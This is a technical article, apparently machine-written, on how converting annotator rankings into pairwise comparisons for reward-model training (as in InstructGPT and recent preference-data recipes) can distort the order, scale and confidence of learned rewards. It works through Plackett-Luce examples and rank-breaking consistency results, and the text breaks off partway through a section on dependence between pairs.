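# How converting annotator rankings into pairwise training signals distorts learned rewards

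## From a ranked list to a reward score

A reward model is a network that gives each answer to a prompt a single score, which should be higher the more people like the answer. Developers of language models train one because nobody can write a rule that captures the quality they want. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the reward defines the goal, but many real tasks come with only descriptive guidelines. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) calls turning such guidelines into a statistical model "reward modelling".

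Reward models for language models are usually trained on preferences between answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method in three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model generate new answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. This last step can involve hundreds of thousands of answers, far more than a team of annotators could read, so the reward model has to score them instead.

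Annotators often give their preferences as rankings, ordering several answers to one prompt from best to worst. Standard training code takes pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, so developers split the ranking into pairs. Statisticians call this *rank breaking*, which *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) defines as extracting pairwise comparisons from a ranking and then applying an estimator that treats each comparison as independent. The comparisons are not independent, because one person made them all in one sitting. Some ways of splitting do no lasting harm, but others may produce rewards that put answers in the wrong order, space them too closely or too widely, or look better supported than they are.

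The reason to collect rankings is that annotators read less for each comparison. An annotator who ranks nine answers settles 36 pairs after reading the prompt and each answer once, apart from some rereading. If 36 different annotators judged one pair each, they would read the prompt 36 times and an answer 72 times in total.

### One prompt in the InstructGPT procedure

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that made this conversion familiar, which OpenAI used to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers per prompt to collect comparisons faster.

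One of the paper's screenshots shows a request to summarise a news article about research on parrots, with several candidate summaries. The contractor first rates each summary on its own from 1 to 7 and marks faults such as failing to follow the instruction. On a separate screen, the contractor then sorts all the summaries into columns from rank 1 (best) to rank 5 (worst). Summaries of similar quality can share a column, and OpenAI encouraged this.

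Suppose the contractor ranks four summaries in the order A, B, C, D. That ranking implies six comparisons: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. A full ranking of K answers implies K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a prompt with four answers yields 6 pairs and a prompt with nine yields 36. Keeping every implied pair is called *all-pairs breaking*. OpenAI kept all of them except ties. Its training set held 33,207 prompts, which would yield between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before it dropped the ties.

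The reward model was itself a language model, with 6 billion parameters, whose final layer OpenAI had replaced with one that outputs a single number. Write r(w) for the score of the preferred answer in a pair and r(l) for the score of the other. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is then for one prompt

loss = −[2 / (K(K−1))] × Σ ln σ(r(w) − r(l))

where the sum runs over all the pairs from that prompt and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference r(w) − r(l) is the *reward gap*. A pair with a gap of 0 adds 0.69 to the sum. If the model already scores the preferred answer higher by 2, the pair adds only 0.13; if it scores that answer lower by 2, the pair adds 2.13. Training therefore moves scores most where the model is confidently at odds with the annotator, and hardly at all where the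 two already agree.

The factor in front of the sum divides by the number of pairs. Lambert points out that without it, a prompt with many answers would contribute more to the total because it generates more pairs. OpenAI also kept each prompt's pairs together in one training step. This saved computation, since the network scored each answer once instead of once for every pair containing it, and it stopped the overfitting that had appeared when the pairs were shuffled into one dataset.

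The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every answer's score doesn't change the loss. OpenAI chose the zero point by convention, shifting all scores before reinforcement learning so that answers written by its contractors averaged 0. But the scores for each prompt can also shift separately, because annotators never compare answers to different prompts. The loss would stay the same if every summary of the parrot article gained 5 points and no answer to any other prompt did. So if an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 1, that is no evidence that annotators would think the first answer better.

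### What recent recipes keep of a ranking

Much of the public work from 2025 and 2026 uses preferences collected in other ways. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. The largest recent human preference datasets are Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Many teams have a language model judge the answers instead. When people judge, they most often compare two answers on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training.

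Several of these recipes also replace the separate reward model with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO applies the same logistic loss to pairs but computes an answer's reward from the language model itself. The reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability after training to its probability before. The choice of pairs matters for DPO just as it does for a reward model.

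Some datasets start as single pairs, so there is no ranking to split. *Arena Human Preference 140k*, which *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) analyses, contains about 140,000 human judgments, each comparing two answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pairs that nobody judged. A large model (Qwen3 32B) wrote the preferred answer and a very small one (Qwen3 0.6B) wrote the rejected answer, because the developers assumed the larger model's answer was better. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's preference data include 125,000 pairs of this kind, another 125,000 that GPT-4.1 judged, and 10,000 from longer conversations.

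Other recipes have a model score several answers and keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. For the Japanese model in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled four answers per prompt and had another model, gpt-oss-120b, score them. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, or with two of the lowest if several tied for the bottom score, and discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports a similar design, also with four scored candidates, but the preferred answer must be the longer one and the two composite scores must differ by at least 1.0. Four answers with no tied scores give six possible pairs, so five of the six are not used in training.

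*Olmo 3* gives a reason for pairing the best answer with the worst. When its developers modernised an older judging pipeline, the new pairs brought no gain over the old data, probably because the models writing the answers had all become good and the paired answers hardly differed. Making sure that the pool included weak models raised the average benchmark score from 55.4 to 56.3, and using the worst answer as the rejected one raised it to 57.4. These results are evidence about what improves a language model, not about whether the learned rewards are accurate. UltraFeedback, a widely used older dataset, instead pairs the best answer with a randomly chosen lower-ranked one.

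Datasets can also contain stars, which pair one good answer with several bad ones but don't rank the bad ones against each other. The expert dataset in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) has 5,386 pairs from 2,243 prompts. Almost 96% of the prompts have exactly one accepted answer, and most have two or three rejected ones.

Some recent work still uses full rankings. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward model to whole rankings without splitting them into pairs, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) does the same for short stretches of simulated robot behaviour. According to the latter, breaking a ranking into pairs keeps the data but discards the ranking's joint structure. What that structure is depends on a model of how annotators produce rankings.

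### True reward plus noise

Annotators disagree with one another. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and the reward model predicted their choices about 72% of the time. A model of their choices therefore has to produce probabilities.

The usual one is a *random utility* model. Each answer i has a true reward r(i). When an annotator looks at it, the impression it makes is

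u(i) = r(i) + noise

with a fresh and independent draw of noise for every answer. The annotator then sorts the answers by impression. An excellent answer usually comes first, but an unlucky draw can drop it to third. Everything else depends on the shape of the noise. Khetan and Oh use the standard choice, the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail to the right. It is popular largely because it leads to simple formulas.

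With two answers, Gumbel noise gives the *Bradley-Terry model*. The probability that the annotator prefers i to j is

P(i over j) = e^r(i) / (e^r(i) + e^r(j)) = σ(r(i) − r(j)).

The reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that i wins. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of ln 2, about 0.69, means odds of two to one. The InstructGPT loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that i wins, averaged over a prompt's pairs.

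With more than two answers, the same noise gives the *Plackett-Luce model*. It is easiest to picture as repeated choice. The annotator picks the best answer from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time with probability proportional to the exponential of the answer's reward. For three answers,

P(A, then B, then C) = [e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C))] × [e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C))].

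The last answer needs no factor because it is the only one left. For K = 2, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes that, like Bradley-Terry, the formula doesn't change when the same constant is added to every reward.

The random utility picture shows more clearly than the formula that whether A ranks above B depends only on the impressions u(A) and u(B). Adding C or ten more answers to the list does not change the probability that A ranks above B. Under the model, each pair in a Plackett-Luce ranking, taken on its own, therefore follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the same rewards. Real annotators may well behave otherwise.

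### Two losses for one ranking

Each of the two formulas gives a loss for training on rankings. A *pairwise loss* sums Bradley-Terry terms over the pairs produced by rank breaking. A *listwise loss* treats the ranking as a whole and is usually the negative logarithm of its Plackett-Luce probability. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two as estimators, using InstructGPT's split into K(K−1)/2 pairs for the first and the full Plackett-Luce likelihood for the second.

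A small example shows the difference. Let three answers have true rewards r(A) = ln 4, r(B) = ln 2 and r(C) = 0. Their exponentials, which serve as weights in both formulas, are 4, 2 and 1. An annotator who follows the Plackett-Luce model produces the six possible rankings with these probabilities:

| Ranking | First choice × second choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/7 × 2/3 | 38.1% |
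| A, C, B | 4/7 × 1/3 | 19.0% |
| B, A, C | 2/7 × 4/5 | 22.9% |
| B, C, A | 2/7 × 1/5 | 5.7% |
| C, A, B | 1/7 × 2/3 | 9.5% |
| C, B, A | 1/7 × 1/3 | 4.8% |

The correct order is the most likely one, but it occurs less than 40% of the time. The probabilities in the three rows that rank A above B add up to 2/3, which is what Bradley-Terry predicts from weights of 4 and 2. The same check gives 2/3 for B above C and 4/5 for A above C.

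Now suppose the annotator returns the ranking A, B, C, and the reward model already has the true rewards. The listwise loss has one term for each choice:

−ln(4/7) − ln(2/3) = 0.560 + 0.405 = 0.965.

The pairwise loss has one term for each pair, in the order A over B, A over C, B over C:

−ln(2/3) − ln(4/5) − ln(2/3) = 0.405 + 0.223 + 0.405 = 1.034.

InstructGPT's version divides the pairwise sum by three, which gives 0.345.

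Both losses include the same term for B against C, but they treat A differently. The listwise loss has one term for A beating B and C together, while the pairwise loss has a separate term for A beating each of them. Multiplying the three pair probabilities gives 16/45, or 35.6%, but the true probability of the ranking is 38.1%. Some probability is lost because three independent comparisons can also form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which is impossible in a ranking. The pairwise products for all six rankings add up to only 37/45, and the cycles account for the remaining 8/45.

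The two losses, 0.965 and 1.034, are on different scales, so the listwise loss's lower value is not a reason to prefer it. Training depends only on which rewards minimize a loss on average over many rankings.

That average also limits how extreme the rewards become. Doubling all three rewards changes the weights to 16, 4 and 1, and lowers the listwise loss on this one ranking to 0.495 and the pairwise loss to 0.507. Tripling them would lower both further. Under either loss, more extreme rewards always fit a single correctly ordered ranking better. The limit comes from the other 62% of rankings, in which the annotator puts some worse answer above a better one. Training therefore infers the size of a reward gap from how often annotators reverse an order, so anything that changes how often reversals appear in the training data can change the gaps.

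### Order, scale, confidence and weight

A conversion can distort rewards by getting their *order* wrong. In the example, this would happen if the reward model scored B above A. Order errors are the most visible kind, and the kind that matters most when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

A reward model gets the *scale* wrong when it puts responses in the right order but makes the gaps between their rewards too small (*compression*) or too large (*inflation*). If the learned rewards are half the true ones, the model predicts that A beats C 67% of the time instead of 80%; if they are double, it predicts 94%. Both errors spoil calibration, the agreement between predicted preference probabilities and observed frequencies. Neither affects the accuracy score, because the model still picks the right winner in every pair.

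The effect of a wrong reward scale depends on how the reward is used. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning maximised the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, with a coefficient that set the penalty's strength. In the basic form of that objective, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the coefficient, so a developer who tunes the coefficient would correct a uniform inflation without noticing it. Uneven inflation is harder to correct. If the gap between A and B doubles while the gap between B and C stays the same, no single coefficient can correct both gaps.

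*Confidence* is how firmly the data support the rewards, whatever their values. Suppose two datasets lead to the same three scores, but one holds 300 comparisons from 300 annotators and the other holds 300 comparisons extracted from 100 rankings of three answers. The two sets of scores may need different error bars, and a developer needs accurate error bars to judge whether A is really better than B.

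Converting rankings into pairs also gives some prompts more weight than others. If every pair counts equally, a prompt with nine ranked answers has six times the influence of a prompt with four. In a dataset that pairs one chosen answer with each rejected answer, a prompt with three rejected answers has three times the influence of a prompt with one. This matters because a reward model is one network with shared parameters, and where it cannot fit every prompt equally well, it will fit the heavily weighted ones better. The weighting would hardly matter if each prompt had its own separate set of scores. InstructGPT evens out the prompts by dividing by the number of pairs, but that is also a choice, since it gives a ranking of nine answers no more influence than a ranking of four, although the annotator supplied more information.

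## Which pairs are kept, and when the choice biases the rewards

A developer who splits a ranking into pairs need not keep all of them, and many recipes keep only one or two. Each kept pair still accurately records what the annotator preferred. But training estimates the size of a reward gap from how often annotators reverse the order of two responses, so the selection changes the learned rewards if it keeps reversals at a different rate from other pairs.

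The three answers with weights of 4, 2 and 1 are enough to show this. In 105 rankings that match the Plackett-Luce probabilities exactly, the six orders occur this often:

| A, B, C | A, C, B | B, A, C | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 24 | 6 | 10 | 5 |

Suppose the developer keeps one pair per ranking, the best answer against the worst. A then beats B in the 20 rankings ordered A, C, B and loses to B in the 6 ordered B, C, A. The other 79 rankings don't pair A with B. A wins 20 of the 26 comparisons, or 76.9%, although the true probability that A beats B is 66.7%.

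The table below gives the same count for other selections of pairs. The last two columns show the reward gaps that minimize the pairwise loss over all 105 rankings. Both true gaps are ln 2, or about 0.69.

| Pairs kept | A over B | A over C | B over C | Gap A to B | Gap B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Winner against the rest | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
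| Last two only | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Adjacent pairs | 0.633 | 0.733 | 0.648 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Top two only | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.545 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Best against worst | 0.769 | 0.889 | 0.706 | 1.20 | 0.88 |
| Everyone against the loser | 0.732 | 0.853 | 0.681 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

Three selections recover the true rewards, two compress them and two inflate them. The order A, B, C is the same in every row, but the scale errors are uneven. Pairing best with worst stretches the upper gap by 74% and the lower one by 26%, so no single penalty coefficient in reinforcement learning could correct both.

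### How a selection tilts the count

The odds in the "top two only" row are compressed because the chance of keeping the pair of A and B depends on which is ranked first. If A is first, B has only C to beat for second place and does so two times in three. If B is first, A beats C four times in five. The pair is therefore more likely to be kept when B is first. This multiplies the true odds of 2 to 1 for A over B by (2/3)/(4/5), reducing them to 1.67 to 1.

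Pairing only the best answer with the worst has the opposite effect, raising the odds that A beats B from 2:1 to 3.33:1 in the kept pairs. When A ranks first, B ranks last one time in three, but when B ranks first, A ranks last only one time in five. A strong answer that loses usually ranks just below the winner, and this selection discards those losses.

If the developer keeps the winner's pairs with *all* the other answers, the order of those other answers no longer matters. A beats B in the 60 rankings that A wins and loses to B in the 30 that B wins, so the ratio is again 2 to 1. Keeping the pair in the last two places doesn't bias the rewards either. Once the annotator has set the winner aside, only two answers are left, and choosing between them is an ordinary Bradley-Terry comparison.

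The remaining two rows each combine two kinds of pairs. Adjacent pairs include the top two, which compress the rewards, and the last two, which give correct rewards, so the compression is milder than with the top two alone. "Everyone against the loser" combines the best-against-worst pairs, which inflate the rewards, with the last two, so the rewards are mildly inflated.

### The rule for full rankings

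The general result comes from research on combining many people's rankings into one. In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (2013), Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues represented each way of breaking rankings into pairs as a graph. Its points are positions in the ranking, and a line joins two positions if the method keeps the pair of answers in them. They proved that all-pairs breaking is consistent under Plackett-Luce, meaning that its estimates approach the true rewards as the data grow without limit. Keeping every pair that involves one of the top k positions is also consistent. Keeping only adjacent pairs, which they call a natural-looking choice, is consistent only if all the answers are equally good.

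Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014) completed the characterization in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*. They showed that a breaking is consistent under Plackett-Luce if and only if it compares the answer at each rank with either all lower-ranked answers or none of them.

Half of the proof is short. If A and B are both still on the list when the annotator makes the k-th choice, the odds of taking A rather than B under Plackett-Luce are e^r(A) to e^r(B), whatever else remains. If the developer records the choice as a win over every remaining answer, taking A adds one A-over-B pair, taking B adds one B-over-A pair, and taking anything else adds neither. The pairs from this step therefore have the same odds, and so do the pairs from any combination of steps. If the developer records only some of the wins, which ones are recorded depends on later places in the ranking,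 and those places depend on which answer won.

These two papers fit the pairs by a method of moments, which finds rewards that reproduce the observed shares of wins. Reward models instead minimize the pairwise loss. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, proved that the same rule holds for that loss and identified the weights it allows. All pairs won by the response at a given rank must have equal weight, but the weight may differ between ranks. A developer could weight each pair won by the top response at one third and each pair won by the runner-up at one half without biasing the rewards.

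Weights may also depend on which two answers a pair contains, as long as A over B counts as much as B over A. The limit on length differences in the LLM-jp-4 recipe meets this condition because it applies whichever answer won, so it adds no bias of its own. The CantoneseLLM v2 recipe violates the condition by keeping a pair only if the longer answer won. Even if annotators prefer a short answer to a long one nine times in ten, the surviving pairs all favour the long one. Such a filter can reverse the order of rewards. It also lets the rewards grow without limit, because Zhao and Xia show that finite rewards minimize the loss only if chains of recorded wins lead from every answer to every other, and with this filter all chains run from longer to shorter answers.

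The 2014 paper shows that at most one pair of positions can be consistent on its own, either the top two or the last two, depending on the noise. The best-against-worst pair is not consistent on its own under any noise distribution the paper covers. An example in the paper gives the top two as the consistent pair under Plackett-Luce. This contradicts the paper's own theorem and seems to be a slip, since the table above shows that the last two are consistent and the top two are not.

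This theory assumes that many people rank the same items, but reward-model training data usually contain only one ranking of each list of answers. The argument still applies, because if the kept pairs have the right odds for every list, the true reward minimizes the expected pairwise loss for any network that can represent it. Zhu and colleagues prove convergence for a simplified reward model in which only the last layer learns and the true reward is a linear function of fixed features. In that model, the error of all-pairs breaking shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rankings. They present this as support for InstructGPT's method, and it is for complete rankings, though InstructGPT's tied answers need separate treatment. Unlike the other methods that are consistent under Gumbel noise, such as winner-against-the-rest, all-pairs breaking is also consistent under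 normal noise if the fit uses the matching formula.

Simulations match the theory. Azari Soufiani and colleagues drew up to 1,000 rankings from Plackett-Luce and found that all-pairs breaking had about the same squared error as fitting the full likelihood, while adjacent pairs did worse. Adjacent pairs also did worst on 5,000 real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had to treat the full-likelihood fit as the truth, and they suspected that Plackett-Luce described the sushi rankings poorly.

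### Biased pairs usually keep the order

No selection in the table put the answers in the wrong order, and *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) proves that this holds in general under Plackett-Luce. When a process keeps one pair per ranking and chooses it by position, the better answer still wins most of the surviving comparisons, whichever positions the process favours.

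If A is a better answer than B, a ranking with A in second place and B in fifth always becomes less probable when the two are swapped. The same holds for any other two places, so among pairs taken from the same two positions, A is ranked above B more often than B is ranked above A.

However, the better answer's majority can become small. Their example has three answers with weights of 14, 5 and 1, and keeps only the top two from each ranking. The answer with weight 5 should beat the answer with weight 1 83.3% of the time, but it does so in only 55.9% of the pairs that are kept. A developer would need far more data to be sure of that order. In their simulations, learning was hardest from neighbouring ranks and became easier as the ranks moved apart. Pairing the best answer with the worst therefore makes the order easy to learn, but it distorts the scale of the rewards.

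The proof covers the majority preference within each pair, but not the scores that a Bradley-Terry fit produces from all the pairs. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues show that ranking answers by how many others they beat recovers the true order. Their simulations suggest that the Bradley-Terry fit does too, but they don't prove it. The guarantee also assumes that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. They give a counterexample in which 80% of rankings put one item first and the rest put it last. If the process keeps only the last two places, that item loses every comparison it appears in.

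Choosing the positions at random avoids all these problems. If every pair in the ranking is equally likely to be chosen, the kept pairs have the true odds, and the only loss is the information in the discarded pairs.

### Partial rankings and separators

Khetan and Oh, citing Azari Soufiani and colleagues, write that "full rank-breaking" is inconsistent, with an error that stays above zero even with infinite data. By "full" they mean keeping every pair that one can read off a *partial* ranking. Their result does not contradict the papers discussed above, because it does not apply to all-pairs breaking of a complete ranking, which satisfies the rule.

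The simplest partial ranking that biases the rewards comes from an annotator who marks only the worst of three answers. If C is the worst, this gives two pairs, A over C and B over C. No pair compares A with B, because the annotator never said which was better. Even if the developer keeps both pairs, they match the "everyone against the loser" row of the table, so the gaps are inflated in the same way.

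To find the pairs that are safe to use, Khetan and Oh look for *separators*. A separator is an answer that the partial ranking places above or below every other answer, and above at least one. Their example has six items. Item a beats all the others, b beats c, both c and d beat e, and e beats f. The order of d relative to b and c is unknown. This ranking implies 13 pairs, but only a and e are separators. Item f is not one because it has nothing below it. The safe pairs are the five in which a beats another item and the one in which e beats f. The other seven, such as b over c and d over e, accurately reflect the annotator's preferences, but using them biases the estimate.

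Each separator has its own *rank-breaking graph*, which links it to every answer below it. The loss for one partial ranking is then

loss = −Σ λ(s) × Σ ln σ(r(s) − r(j))

where the first sum runs over the separators s and the second over the answers j below s. The weight λ(s) is the same for all of one separator's pairs, as the consistency rule demands. Its value does not affect consistency, but it does affect how precise the rewards are for a given amount of data.

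Khetan and Oh recommend weighting each pair by λ = 1/(K − p) for a separator in position p out of K. Since K − p answers lie below the separator, its pairs have a total weight of 1. In a full ranking of four answers, the winner's three pairs count one third each, the runner-up's two pairs count one half each, and the last pair counts 1. Equal weights would give the winner three times the influence of the third-placed answer. The recommended weights bring the pairwise loss closer to the listwise loss, which also has one term for each choice the annotator makes.

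Khetan and Oh's weights could also help balance prompts with lists of different lengths. InstructGPT gives every prompt a total weight of 1. With Khetan and Oh's weights, a full ranking of K answers has a total weight of K − 1, so a ranking of nine counts 8 and a ranking of four counts 3. This 8 to 3 ratio falls between InstructGPT's equal weights and the 36 to 6 ratio that would result from weighting all pairs equally.

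The gain from the recommended weights can be large when list lengths differ a lot. In one of their simulations, 1,024 users each ranked their top 8 of 128 items, and 81,920 others each chose a favourite from a smaller set. When the smaller set had only two items, weighting all pairs equally gave roughly ten times the squared error of the recommended weights, because the thousands of pairs from the long lists outweighed the rest. When all lists had the same length, the gain was a modest constant factor. InstructGPT's lists of four to nine items are much closer to the equal-length case. Zhao and Xia improved the precision further with a second round of fitting that gave more weight to pairs whose first-round scores were close.

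Khetan and Oh compared their estimator with one that used the same number of readable pairs, chosen at random. The random-pair estimator was inconsistent, and its error stopped falling as the data grew. With few rankings, though, it could have the smaller error despite its bias, because its estimates varied less from sample to sample.

### What an exact likelihood costs

A developer could avoid rank breaking by computing the Plackett-Luce probability of the partial ranking directly. This is easy for some partial rankings. For example, the probability that A comes first and B second is the product of two choice probabilities, and the order of the remaining answers does not matter. The calculation is harder when the annotator leaves the order above some answer unstated. If the annotator says only that C came last of three, the probability is the sum of the probabilities of two rankings, A,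 B, C and B, A, C. If the annotator identifies the item in position p and says only which items are above it, the sum covers all (p − 1)! orders of those items. For the tenth position, that is 362,880 terms for every ranking in the data.

Using only the separator's pairs with the items below it cuts this to K − p terms. Khetan and Oh estimate that doing so increases the error by a factor of p, ignoring logarithmic factors, because the method discards everything the ranking reveals about the items above the separator. Their *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) offers a compromise that keeps comparisons between groups of items as well as between single items. The user can raise a limit on the complexity of these comparisons to recover some of the lost accuracy, which takes more computing time.

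Most of this work is designed for large catalogues, with hundreds of items per list. Annotators of language models rank four or nine answers, so the exact sum can often be computed. The worst case with nine answers is a label that marks only the lowest-ranked one, which leaves 8! = 40,320 possible orders for the rest. The program can reduce this work by summing over sets of already placed answers, ignoring the order within each set, because eight answers form only 256 sets. For short lists, saving computation is therefore a weak reason to accept biased pairs.

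### Top-k lists, best-of-N choices and best-and-worst pairs

The table applies the rule to the forms most common in preference data, for four answers where A is the best and D the worst. The last column gives the number of orders over which the exact likelihood sums.

| What the annotator states | Readable pairs | Safe pairs | Orders to sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Top two, in order | 5 | 5 | 1 |
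| Best only | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Best and worst | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Worst only | 3 | 0 | 6 |

*Top-k lists* let a developer keep all the readable pairs, because every listed answer is a separator. In Khetan and Oh's simulations of such lists, the pairwise estimate was as accurate as the full likelihood with their weights, and somewhat less accurate with equal weights. But top-k lists lack information about weak answers, which seldom reach the top. In the same simulations, errors for weak items were much larger when the separators were all near the top than when they were spread over the list. This matters for a reward model, which has to recognise bad answers as well as good ones. Ranking only the bottom of the list is worse. When simulated users ranked the bottom 8 of 128 items, about 200 of the 1,024 items in the catalogue never appeared in a usable comparison.

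*Best-of-N choices*, in which the annotator picks one answer and leaves the rest unranked, do not bias the rewards if the developer pairs the chosen answer with every rejected one. Saha and Gopalan (2019) use this property in a search algorithm in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*. The algorithm repeatedly offers small sets of items, counts each winner as beating every other item in its set, and eliminates items whose win rate against a strong reference item falls clearly below one half. Its guarantee of finding the best item depends on these win rates being unbiased.

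Pairing the winner with one randomly chosen loser, as UltraFeedback does, also doesn't bias the rewards. Each loser is equally likely to be chosen, so the winner's pairs count equally on average. Always pairing the winner with the runner-up would compress the rewards.

*Best-and-worst pairs* occur in two versions. In the first, an annotator or a judging model ranks or scores all the answers and the developer keeps only the top and bottom ones, as in the recipes for Olmo 3 and LLM-jp-4. The inflation then grows with the number of candidates. Suppose one of N answers has true odds of 2 to 1 against each of the others, which are equally good. The good answer comes first with probability 2/(N + 1), and a particular rival then comes last with probability 1/(N − 1). The rival comes first with probability 1/(N + 1), and the good answer then comes last with probability 2/(N(N − 1)). Multiplying the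 probabilities within each case and dividing the first product by the second gives odds of N to 1 that the good answer is preferred when the two are paired. With four candidates the learned gap is ln 4 instead of ln 2, twice the true size, and with sixteen it is four times the true size.

This calculation assumes that the judge's rankings vary as Plackett-Luce predicts, which would not be true of a judging model that returns nearly the same scores every time. The direction of the error still matters, because sampling more candidates per prompt to get clearer pairs also makes the learned gaps larger. A developer who changes the number of candidates may therefore have to retune the penalty coefficient.

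In the second version, the annotator names the best and worst of four answers without ranking the middle two. This gives five pairs, but only the three that include the best answer can be kept without biasing the rewards. The other two compare each middle answer with the worst, which repeats the "everyone against the loser" pattern among the last three places. Dropping them would discard the annotator's choice of worst answer. The exact likelihood is the better choice here because it only requires summing over the two possible orders of the middle answers.

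### When the annotator decides how much to rank

The guarantees for partial rankings assume that the form of each ranking is fixed in advance. Khetan and Oh use forms such as "the best, then the second best, then the rest", and the annotator only fills in the answers. They don't analyze cases in which the form depends on the annotator's preferences, but annotators often decide for themselves where to stop ranking or which answers to tie.

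Stopping a ranking early does not bias the rewards if the decision to stop depends only on choices already made. Suppose an annotator ranks all three answers when A comes first and otherwise names only the winner. In the 105 rankings, B then beats C 70 times and loses 35 times, which is the correct ratio of 2 to 1, and the other two pairs also have the correct ratios. The annotator decides whether to make the second choice before making it, so that choice still follows the model.

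Now suppose the annotator always names the winner but records a second place only if it goes to A or B, because C seems too poor to recommend. The second place is then missing from the 20 rankings that run A, C, B but recorded in the 40 that run A, B, C. B now beats C in 70 of 85 comparisons, or 82.4% instead of 66.7%, and A beats C in 84.8% instead of 80%. A still beats B in the correct two thirds of their comparisons, but because the rewards have to fit all three pairs at once, the learned gap from A to B shrinks to 0.59. The gap from B to C nearly doubles, from 0.69 to 1.35. The reward model would learn that C is much worse than it is, although every recorded pair comes from a separator. Asking every annotator for the top two answers avoids this problem, which is likely when annotators are asked to rank as many answers as they find worth ranking.

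## Why pairs from one ranking are not independent evidence

If annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model, keeping every pair of a full ranking leads to the true rewards, as the previous section explained. But the pairwise loss overstates how much evidence those pairs provide. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and the loss counts them as 36 independent judgments even though they all come from one person's ordering.

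### One judgment, many pairs

If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C follows without any further judgment. In a ranking of nine answers, the eight pairs of neighbours determine the other 28 pairs. Six separate comparisons among four answers could come out in 64 ways, but a ranking of four answers has only 24 possible outcomes. For nine answers, the corresponding numbers are about 69 billion and 362,880.

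A developer can't solve this by dropping the implied pairs, because neighbouring pairs on their own compress the rewards.

Misjudging one answer in a ranking of K answers can also mislabel K−1 pairs. In a random utility model, the annotator forms one noisy impression of each answer, so the same nine noise draws affect all 36 pairs from a ranking of nine. If the annotator misses a factual error in the worst answer and ranks it first, all eight pairs containing that answer are wrong. If 36 people had each judged one pair, the same oversight by one of them would have mislabeled only one pair.

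Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, treats comparisons as independent when a different person makes each one, and as probably dependent when one person makes several. In the review's main example, 303 students in Vienna compared six universities two at a time. A student could prefer London to Paris, Paris to Milan and Milan to London, so each comparison could reveal something the others had not. Cattelan notes that when a person instead picks a favourite from a list, the paired comparisons never really take place, and no such inconsistency can appear. The same is true of pairs extracted from a ranking.

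### The rewards stay right, but the error bars shrink

This dependence does not bias the learned rewards. Each pair taken alone still has the right odds, so all-pairs breaking recovers the true rewards.

Copying data has a similar effect. If a developer repeats every comparison ten times in a dataset, the best-fitting rewards stay the same. But a program that counts the copies as new data reports error bars about 3.2 times too narrow, because they shrink with the square root of the number of observations.

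*A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) shows that the all-pairs fit finds the rewards at which every answer's predicted average rank equals its observed average rank. If an answer has an average rank of 2.3 in the lists that include it, the learned rewards must predict 2.3. This holds however strongly the pairs depend on one another. For full rankings under Plackett–Luce, treating the pairs as independent therefore doesn't distort the order or scale of the rewards, only the confidence placed in them.

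### The case of K equally good answers

The size of the error is easiest to calculate when many annotators rank the same K answers and all the answers are equally good. Every order is then equally likely, and within any single pair, each answer has a 50% chance of being ranked higher.

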